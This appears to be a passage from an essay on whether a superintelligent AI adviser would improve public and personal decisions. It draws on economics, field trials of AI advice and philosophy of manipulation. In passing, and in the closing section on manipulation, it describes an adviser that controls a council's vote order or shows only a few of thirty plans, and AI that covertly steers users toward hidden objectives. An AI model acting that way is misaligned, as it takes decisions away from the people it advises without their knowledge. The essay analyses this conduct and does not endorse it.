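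In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replied that AI could also decentralize power. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge, in fields such as marketing and supply, is at headquarters, while a manual covers many of the local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner might forecast demand as well as a chain does and no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubted that a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. A superintelligent adviser could likewise advise millions of people separately, instead of serving one central planner, and leave prices to coordinate them.

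Another reply came from cpwalker, who builds AI systems for legal work. According to that reply, *Context Engineering*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat knowledge as either stuck in someone's head or fully available to headquarters, with no loss or cost in the transfer. In practice, someone has to decide what an AI system should learn from. A start-up might spend its first three years agreeing to risky contracts to win customers. An AI system that reads all of them could conclude that such terms are the company's normal standard. A lawyer who worked there at the time would know that the company accepted the terms to win customers, but the contracts don't record that reason.

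A superintelligent adviser might learn the reason from the company's emails, if anybody wrote it down. If the lawyers only discussed it in person, the adviser would have to infer it or ask. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accepted that machines do worse on rare cases and unusual tastes, though they expected this weakness to shrink.

Hayek said in 1945 that local knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics. Daron Acemoglu (2023) concluded from this that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with such knowledge, which seems too strong. The statistics of 1945 were totals and averages, whereas an AI system can read individual messages and sensor readings. A superintelligence with full data would probably overcome much of the problem of tacit knowledge, at least where people's work leaves detailed records.

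The adviser's data and intelligence would help much less with knowledge that does not exist yet. When tin becomes expensive, an engineer at a canning company may spend a week testing a substitute. Until she does, nobody knows whether it works, and no record contains the answer. The adviser might think of the substitute first, but someone would still have to test it. Wants can also be new. Lange himself observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets, so no earlier survey could have measured it properly.

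The adviser might slow the growth of knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a model in which people who work on their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. AI recommendations replace some of that work, so shared knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. In a summary of the research, MIT noted that the overall effect on people's welfare is unclear at first glance, because each person also benefits from better recommendations. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large any harm would be.

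### Three residents and a bridge

Even people who know exactly what they want may not report it honestly. Suppose a bridge would cost 90. Adam values it at 50, Beth at 40 and Carl at 30. The total is 120, so they should build it. They agree to build the bridge if their reported values add up to at least 90, and to share the cost in proportion to what they report.

If everyone is honest, Adam pays 50/120 of the cost, or 37.5, Beth pays 30 and Carl pays 22.5. But Adam can do better by reporting 20. The reports then add up to exactly 90, so the bridge still goes ahead and he pays only 20. Beth is also tempted, because if the others were honest, she could report 30 and cut her payment from 30 to about 24.5. But if Adam reports 20 and Beth reports 30, the total is only 80, so the bridge isn't built and all three lose something they would have paid for.

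The Irish Times gave a similar example with one buyer and one seller. A company says it will provide a service for no less than $200, although $150 would be profitable. The customer claims a limit of $100 but would pay $170. Any price between $150 and $170 would suit both, yet they may fail to agree because each is bluffing.

Mechanism design, the study of such problems, grew partly out of the calculation debate. According to the Nobel Prize's *Speed read* on the subject, discussions between people such as Lange and Hayek led economists to think of institutions as ways of communicating. Leonid Hurwicz then built a general theory of such institutions. The Nobel Prize (2018) website credits him with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. A rule is incentive compatible if people do best for themselves by reporting honestly.

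One such rule for the bridge charges each resident only the part of the cost that the other two reports don't cover. Beth and Carl report 70 between them, so Adam pays 20 whether he reports 20, 50 or 500. If he reports less than 20, he loses a bridge worth 50 to him. He therefore has no reason to lie. Under the same rule, Beth pays 10 and Carl pays nothing.

But these payments come to 30 and the bridge costs 90, so someone else has to pay the other 60. Adam and Beth could also cheat together by both reporting 60, and then nobody would pay anything. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can always make honesty each person's best choice, build exactly the projects worth building and raise exactly what they cost. That includes any rule a superintelligence might invent. To get round the proof, the adviser would have to know what people want without relying on what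 they report.

### Watching people instead of asking them

An adviser with unrestricted data access could ignore Adam's report of how much he wants the bridge and estimate its value to him from how often he takes the ferry. If Adam knows this, he has a reason to take the ferry less until the council has decided. If he does, the adviser underestimates how much he wants the bridge, and he misses trips that he wanted to make. Misreporting only produces false information, but changing behaviour to influence the estimate also wastes time and effort.

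In an experiment in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) offered people money if an app placed them in a particular category based only on how they used their phones. Participants changed their phone use to qualify. The researchers then estimated how hard each habit was to fake and gave less weight to the easy ones. The resulting rules did better than ordinary ones when people knew how the scoring worked.

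An adviser could go further in this direction than the researchers did. It could also use records from before anyone knew they would count, which would work well for a single decision. But if the city allocates money this way every year, people will learn what raises their scores. Keeping the scoring rule secret would slow them down, but it would also prevent them from examining and challenging the reasons for a decision.

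People can change their behavior in response to a score without deceiving anyone. If a family loses its housing support when its income passes a certain level, a parent may turn down extra shifts. The adviser would see the family's income accurately, but the rule would have lowered it. Complete surveillance would not remove this effect, and it would give people a reason to keep things off the record. Superintelligence and full data would therefore make misreporting much harder, but people would still have reasons to influence what the adviser sees.

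### Aid in Togo and benefits in the Netherlands

During the pandemic in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send money quickly to its poorest citizens, but it had no register of household incomes. Working with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly, it used mobile phone records instead. The researchers surveyed several thousand people about their living standards and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The programme then sent payments directly to the phones of people in the 100 poorest cantons, or local districts, whom the model estimated to be living on less than $1.25 a day. It eventually reached about 138,000 people.

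*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) measured the method's exclusion errors, which occur when people poor enough to qualify do not get the money. The phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the location-based alternatives the government had considered. It made 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a full register of households would have made, but Togo had no such register. The results therefore support using phone data in an emergency when better records are missing. Togo's citizens also had little chance to adapt their phone use to the scheme, because it was new. People without phones missed out whatever their income.

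The Dutch tax authority had a great deal of data about citizens. From 2013 it used a model to score the risk of childcare benefit applications. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why they had scored highly. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

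By common estimates, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many had made only small paperwork mistakes but had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

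The model did not cause all of this harm, since the accusations began years before the authority introduced it. Officials also applied a rule that turned a small error into a ruinous debt. More accurate predictions would have sent fewer innocent families for examination but would not have changed what happened to a family with one missing receipt. An error in Togo meant that someone missed a modest payment, while in the Netherlands a family could lose its home. The damage an allocation system does depends partly on how people respond to its mistakes, which better data does not determine.

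### What a benefit is worth a century from now

Lange thought computers would be most valuable for long-term planning, which he said markets could never do properly. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a large investment changes those conditions by creating new incomes, techniques and wants. A planner could instead choose a goal, such as the fastest possible growth in national income over some period, and have a computer work out the prices that would serve it. But someone has to choose the goal, which includes deciding how much to count benefits that arrive long after the people who paid for them have died.

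Economists usually handle this with a discount rate, r. A benefit of B that arrives in t years is worth this much today:

B / (1 + r)^t

Small differences in the rate have large effects over a century. At 1.4 per cent, $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $249 today. At 4.3 per cent, it is worth about $15. Partha Dasgupta compared these two rates in *Discounting Climate Change* (2008). The lower one came from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government and the higher one from earlier work by William Nordhaus. Both fit a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

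r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The number η describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The pure rate of time preference, δ, lowers the value of a benefit simply because it comes later.

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
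| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 3.0% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% | $15 |

Growth and η are the same on both sides of this comparison, so the gap comes entirely from δ. Stern's 0.1 per cent represents the yearly chance that humanity will not survive to receive the benefit, which adds up to about 10 per cent over a century. That chance is a matter of fact, so a good adviser might improve the estimate. Nobody defends the other 2.9 percentage points as a risk of extinction. With δ at 3 per cent, a benefit to someone born a century later counts about one-nineteenth as much as the same benefit to an equally rich person now. Whether a person's date of birth should matter this much is an ethical question that more data cannot answer.

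The choice of η is also partly ethical, although it does not contribute to this gap. If η were 2 instead of 1, Stern's rate would rise to 2.7 per cent, and the $1,000 would be worth about $70.

Nordhaus and others who prefer the higher rate also have a factual argument. They match the rate to what investments earn. If money can earn 4.3 per cent a year, $15 invested today will grow to about $1,000 in a century, so a project that costs $20 to produce the same $1,000 wastes $5. This argument does not require anyone to care less about future people, but it assumes that somebody will invest the $15 and leave it alone for a century, and that money could make up for whatever harm the project would have prevented.

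The adviser could help with the facts in this argument, such as likely growth and returns. If it remained uncertain about them, it should average the present values rather than the rates, as Martin Weitzman argued in 1998. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4 or 4.3 per cent, the average present value is $132, whereas discounting at the midpoint, 2.85 per cent, gives only about $60. Uncertainty about future returns therefore gives the distant future more weight than discounting at the average rate would. It is much less clear that a city should average over moral views about δ in the same way.

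Suppose relocation in the coastal city costs 100 million more today than the barrier but prevents 1,000 million of flood damage a century from now. Leaving everything else aside, relocation is the better plan if the discount rate is below about 2.3 per cent. It is therefore better at Stern's rate, while the barrier is better at Nordhaus's, even though both sides accept the same flood forecast.

### Arrow's theorem

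If the residents disagree about such things, the adviser might try to combine their views. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. How the group ranks A against B must depend only on how its members rank those two. And no single person can always get their way.

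Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose the city has three equally large groups. Residents of the low districts rank the barrier first, relocation second and waiting third. Young families rank relocation first, waiting second and the barrier third. Inland taxpayers rank waiting first, the barrier second and relocation third. Two-thirds of the city prefer the barrier to relocation, two-thirds prefer relocation to waiting, and two-thirds prefer waiting to the barrier. Whichever plan the council picks, a majority prefers another.

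If the council votes on two plans at a time and keeps the winner, the plan that enters last will win. An adviser that suggests the order of the votes could decide the result without changing anyone's mind or saying anything false.

Arrow's theorem applies to every possible rule, so even a more intelligent adviser cannot avoid it. But the theorem does not make all group decisions arbitrary. If people disagree only about how high to build the barrier, and each prefers heights closer to their own ideal, the middle person's ideal height beats every other height in a majority vote. Practical voting systems also work by giving up one of Arrow's conditions.

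The theorem's more important limitation here is that it uses only rankings, which don't show whether someone slightly prefers the barrier or would be devastated to lose their home. With unrestricted data access, the adviser might estimate how strongly each resident feels, but to add up their gains and losses it would need a common scale. Records can show that Adam would give up a month's pay to stay in his house, but a month's pay may mean much less to Adam than to Beth. Setting that scale involves a judgement about how much each person's interests count. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their feelings if they knew that strong ones carried extra weight.

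### Mapping the options

Defenders of the adviser can reply that it could be useful without settling any of these ethical questions. It could work out how each plan would affect each group and rule out any plan that is worse for everyone than some other plan. For example, neither Stern nor Nordhaus would choose a route for the barrier that costs more than another, takes longer to build and protects fewer people in every district. Governments presumably make many mistakes of this kind, and a superintelligence could find them.

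The adviser could also find plans that nobody had considered. If relocation benefits some residents by 120 and costs others 80, a payment of 100 from the winners to the losers leaves both groups 20 better off. But to set the payment, the adviser needs to know how much the losers would lose, and they have a reason to overstate it, just as Adam had a reason to understate the value of the bridge.

The more groups a decision affects, the less often one plan is better for all of them. If ten groups were each equally likely to prefer either of two plans, independently of one another, they would all agree only once in 512 times. Real groups share many interests, so they would agree more often, but most large public decisions still leave somebody worse off. Some long-term choices may also have to be made before the adviser is available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that agreements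 to share power after highly capable AI arrives, for example, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

The adviser could report what the choice between the remaining plans depends on. For example, it could tell the council that relocation is better at discount rates below 2.3 per cent and the barrier is better at higher ones, and leave the councillors to decide how much they owe to people born a century from now. But the council would be choosing for itself only if it saw every serious plan. If the adviser showed it only three of thirty, the adviser would have made much of the choice.

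## Whether people decide better with AI advice

Even if the adviser shows the council every serious plan, the councillors still have to understand the advice, believe it and act on it. Under the first half of premise 4, they would then decide better than they would have alone. Researchers can test this only with weaker systems, and they usually do so by giving AI advice to some people and not to others. On average the advice helps, but people who have it often do worse than the AI system would alone. In several trials, decisions that seemed better made no clear difference to outcomes.

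### People, AI systems and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well people did it with the system's help. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. To compare the experiments, the researchers used Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

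People with AI help beat people without it by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI system, by 0.23. Where people were better than the system, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with letting the system decide. Two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues took from a single study show both patterns:

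| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI system. People can go wrong by over-relying on a system, which means accepting its advice without checking it, or by under-relying on it, which means ignoring good advice. If people always end up with either their own answer or the system's, then:

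accuracy together = h + g × P(AI right, person wrong) − b × P(AI wrong, person right)

Here h is the person's accuracy when working alone, g is the share of good corrections that the person accepts, and b is the share of correct answers that the person gives up for the system's wrong ones. A person under-relies on the system when g is too low and over-relies on it when b is too high.

Suppose people and the AI system make their mistakes independently. On the hotel reviews, someone who sided with the system in a random 78 per cent of these cases would score 69 per cent. The participants scored the same, so they may not have been judging the advice at all. On the birds, siding with the system at random could only have lowered people's accuracy from 81 per cent towards 73. To reach 90 per cent, they must have recognised many of the system's mistakes.

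The pooled experiments are limited as evidence about advice in real life. Researchers chose the tasks, about 85 per cent of the results came from choices among fixed options, and the effects varied widely for reasons that the analysis only partly explains. The AI systems are also old, but experiments with newer language models have produced similar results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

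Premise 4 compares deciding with an adviser to deciding without one, so the gain of 0.64 supports it. But a superintelligent adviser would be better than people at nearly everything, and in these experiments people didn't get the full benefit of a system that was better than they were at the task.

### Better medical notes and similar recoveries

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore it.

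In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

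When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered the call.

At first, clinicians using the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers at acting on alerts, the figure fell to 20 per cent. Before these changes, treatment errors were only about 4 per cent lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. During that first month, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician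 may not have seen them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who judged the notes. More importantly, those doctors never met the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was.

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the data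 were consistent with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The notes were again clearly better with the tool, with 74 per cent higher odds that the clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis.

The trial's main weakness is that treatment seldom failed in either group. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. The result therefore does not rule out a small average benefit, which can include large benefits for individual patients and their families. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

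Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. Since few alerts were bad, the clinicians' usual mistake was presumably failing to follow good advice fully.

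A study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, gives another reason to doubt judgements based on notes. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined the same patient separately and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, analysed 660 visits and used 491 of them for the doctors' blind comparisons.

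The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients after reading the comments. University doctors who saw only the paperwork preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The revised plans did not detect significantly more disease.

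The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were barely better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plan closer to the doctor's. This comparison uses the doctor's plan as the standard, but doctors also make mistakes. The workers were also planning for many patients they would normally have referred to a doctor. Even so, the contrast between the two groups of reviewers makes the lower error rates in Penda's notes weaker evidence that its patients received better care.

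### From the question to the final answer

Members of the public have less training than clinicians in using medical advice. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short accounts of a medical problem, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They asked participants to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a comparison group that could use their usual methods, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

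When given the full accounts directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and the comparison group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

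The transcripts show that relevant conditions went missing at two stages. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of cases, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole account. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Participants' final answers named a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39 per cent were right, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

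Some of the errors came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The experiment's main weakness is that the participants were acting out an illness. Someone who actually has the headache knows how it feels and has much more reason to ask another question.

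In business, the difficulty of choosing among suggestions affected some people much more than others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an assistant based on GPT-4. The journal version reports that the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant than similar ones without it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent.

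The two groups apparently asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they put different parts of it into practice. For example, an assistant might suggest both cutting prices and advertising. A shopkeeper who knows her costs can see that a price cut would wipe out her profit, while one who has never worked them out may try it because it is easy. The groups split by past performance are smaller than those in the main comparison, so the sizes of the gain and the loss are uncertain. If the pattern is real, advice that leaves the average unchanged can still widen the gap between people who were already succeeding and those who were not.

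### Following advice and judging its value

People sometimes take advice from an AI system readily. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Some had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a personal matter such as their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group had a casual conversation with it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 per cent of those who discussed a personal matter later said they had followed the advice. The figure was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

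Two to three weeks later, the people who had received advice felt no better than those who had only chatted. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts of what they had done. Well-being after a few weeks is also a crude measure of how good a decision was, since leaving a bad job could be right and still make someone miserable for a month. The trial shows that many people will act on an AI system's personal advice after one short conversation, but it doesn't show whether they decided well.

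People who take advice do not judge its quality reliably either. All the Penda clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult thought it had improved their care, and the health workers in Kano overwhelmingly found their model's comments helpful. Korom and colleagues also noticed that patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek treatment elsewhere (about 8 per cent did, compared with 12 per cent of patients given only appropriate ones), presumably because many were pleased to have been given something.

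Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice the difference between a strong AI system and a weaker one. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions from a short interview with its owner, then bargained with the other agents on its own. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

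In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, while half of all items sold for $12 or less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

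Participants saw the results of all four runs before learning which models had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were a small group of volunteers from an AI company, trading things they could do without. The agents also made the decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected a bad bargain if asked.

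Some of Opus's advantage came at other people's expense. An extra deal usually benefits both sides, but when the seller gets $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more. If everyone had the same strong agent, much of the price advantage would disappear, but any gain from more trades would remain. If only some people had a superintelligent adviser, it might help them make better decisions for themselves but leave the people they bargain with worse off, perhaps without either side realising it.

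### What a more capable adviser would change

Most of these studies used GPT-4o or similarly capable models, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Better models would make fewer mistakes like the one about bleeding around the brain. They would also depend less on the user's first question. A good doctor who hears "I have a terrible headache" asks how quickly it came on, and a superintelligence would presumably ask even better questions. With unrestricted data access, it would already have the patient's medical history.

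More information does not always help much, though. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. A more capable model would probably have made better use of the same symptoms, but it would still have to rely on patients to report pains that no instrument had measured.

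Greater accuracy would also nearly eliminate the harm from accepting bad advice. Suppose a person facing a series of two-way choices is right 70 per cent of the time, the adviser is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 decisions, the adviser would correctly contradict the person 2,997 times and wrongly contradict them seven times. If the person sided with the adviser in a random 80 per cent of those disagreements, they would be right in about 94 per cent of all decisions. They would still make about 60 times as many mistakes as the adviser, nearly all of them by rejecting good advice.

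A person would gain by overruling such an adviser only if they were more than 400 times as likely to overrule it when it was wrong as when it was right. Both the people who used language models in the experiment by Bean and colleagues and the health workers in Kano could barely tell good suggestions from bad. On these numbers, people would do best to follow every recommendation, as long as the seven errors were no worse than the rest.

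Under-reliance is partly caused by the people being advised, so a more intelligent adviser would not automatically remove it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, telling people how confident the system was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average to how well they performed with its help. A superintelligence could presumably explain itself much better than those systems did. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI system justified it badly, so the quality of a justification can affect whether people take advice. But Penda got more of its clinicians to act on alerts partly by showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and that comparison has no bearing on whether a particular alert is correct.

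A superintelligent adviser could do more to fit its advice to what people are able to do, but some would still lack the means to follow it. It could see from the struggling shopkeeper's accounts that she should not cut her prices, and suggest one step at a time instead of ten ideas at once, but it could not give her the money for a better location. Several clinicians at Penda asked for advice that took account of the medicines they could get. A better system could provide that, but it could not restock a drug that a clinic had run out of. In the coastal city, a resident may understand that she should move before the next flood and still be unable to afford the deposit on a flat inland.

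## How manipulation differs from honest guidance

Premise 4 also requires that people's decisions remain their own, and even a good decision can fail that requirement. Penda ranks its clinicians against their colleagues, which some people would call fair encouragement and others mild manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some things an adviser might well do count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

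### Persuasion, nudges, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Suppose the adviser shows the council its flood forecasts and explains how it made them. If a councillor finds a mistake and votes for the barrier, the adviser has failed to persuade her but has treated her honestly.

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making it much more expensive. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term, and their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. Some nudges only supply information, while others work through habits of mind that people hardly notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose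 an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A nudge for someone's own good may be paternalistic whether or not it is manipulative.

Deception is an attempt to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and it can be done using only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but the listener may conclude that this flight is dangerous.

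Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option but doesn't impair their judgement. If a mayor threatens to cut off the water to every house whose owner refuses to sell, the owners fully understand their position and may reason carefully about it before selling.

Manipulation seems to lie somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but defining it as everything in between would be far too broad, as the philosopher Michael Klenk pointed out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024). That definition would include many harmless things, such as dressing smartly for a job interview, which is neither a rational argument nor a threat.

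### Hidden influence, trickery and indifference

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the people affected are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If a friend tells you she wants you to stop drinking, you can weigh her wish against your own. You can't do that if she secretly fills your social media feed with articles about alcohol and weight gain, so the decision is less your own even if it is a good one.

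Researchers often apply this idea to AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see. But Klenk observed that the hidden element might be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the message. If hiding the origin is enough, any unlabelled AI-written text is manipulative. If hiding the mechanism is enough, a superintelligence might manipulate people with every sentence, since few listeners would understand why its explanations worked so well on them. Whether the adviser hides its objective is a more useful test, because an honest adviser could always state it.

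Some manipulation is also open. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make a house smell homely, and buyers may know exactly why. A child who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answered this kind of objection by saying that people who know about such pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and give in for bad reasons. That seems a poor description of a parent who buys the phone to get some peace, since the parent could have refused and the child offered no reasons. Klenk added the practical objection that if manipulation has to be hidden, the obvious remedy is for victims to get better at spotting it, even though the manipulator is the one who ought to change.

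Robert Noggle (1996) treated manipulation as a form of trickery. In his account, people's beliefs should be true, their desires should be for things they have reason to want, and their emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife and makes him feel unjustified jealousy. Manipulators can also misdirect attention by getting someone to dwell on a minor point and overlook a major one. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considered Noggle's account the most significant attempt to clarify the concept.

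In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards the belief or emotion as faulty. An adviser that sincerely overestimates the danger of floods and frightens people about them is therefore mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the same adviser could be manipulating people without realising it.

Nagging is also a problem for this account, because the parent can give in without believing or feeling anything inappropriate. In 2020 Noggle widened the definition to cover attempts to get someone to make a mistake, mainly to include pressure. In a 2025 book he counted acting against one's own better judgement as such a mistake, which is what the parent does by buying the phone while still thinking it a bad idea.

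Klenk objected that this approach relies on the manipulator's intentions, which an AI system may not have. He described web designers who let software test many versions of a page and keep the one that produces the most sales. That page may mislead customers even though nobody meant it to.

According to Klenk, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The aim can be a system's function rather than a person's intention. If a video site chooses the next video because it will keep you watching, and not because it gives you a reason to watch, the site manipulates you even if nobody at the company thought about it.

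Klenk suggested detecting such indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. He acknowledged that his account still needs to specify what revealing reasons involves. He also worried that it might classify all generative AI as manipulative, since a program that only predicts likely text is by nature indifferent to reasons.

On Klenk's account, an adviser is also manipulating a councillor if it gives her accurate and relevant reasons only because it has worked out that she responds best to them. This seems a harsh verdict on one conversation, since she hears exactly what an honest adviser would have told her. It is more reasonable when applied to the adviser, because next time it may work out that something else would move her more.

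Some philosophers no longer look for a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argued that it is a cluster of features, none of them essential, so cases shade from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent. Klenk thought that definitions which list alternatives, such as trickery or pressure, make manipulation harder to prevent. For example, a warning label may work against hidden influence but not against nagging.

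### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues wanted criteria of manipulation that researchers could apply to an AI system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They identified four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

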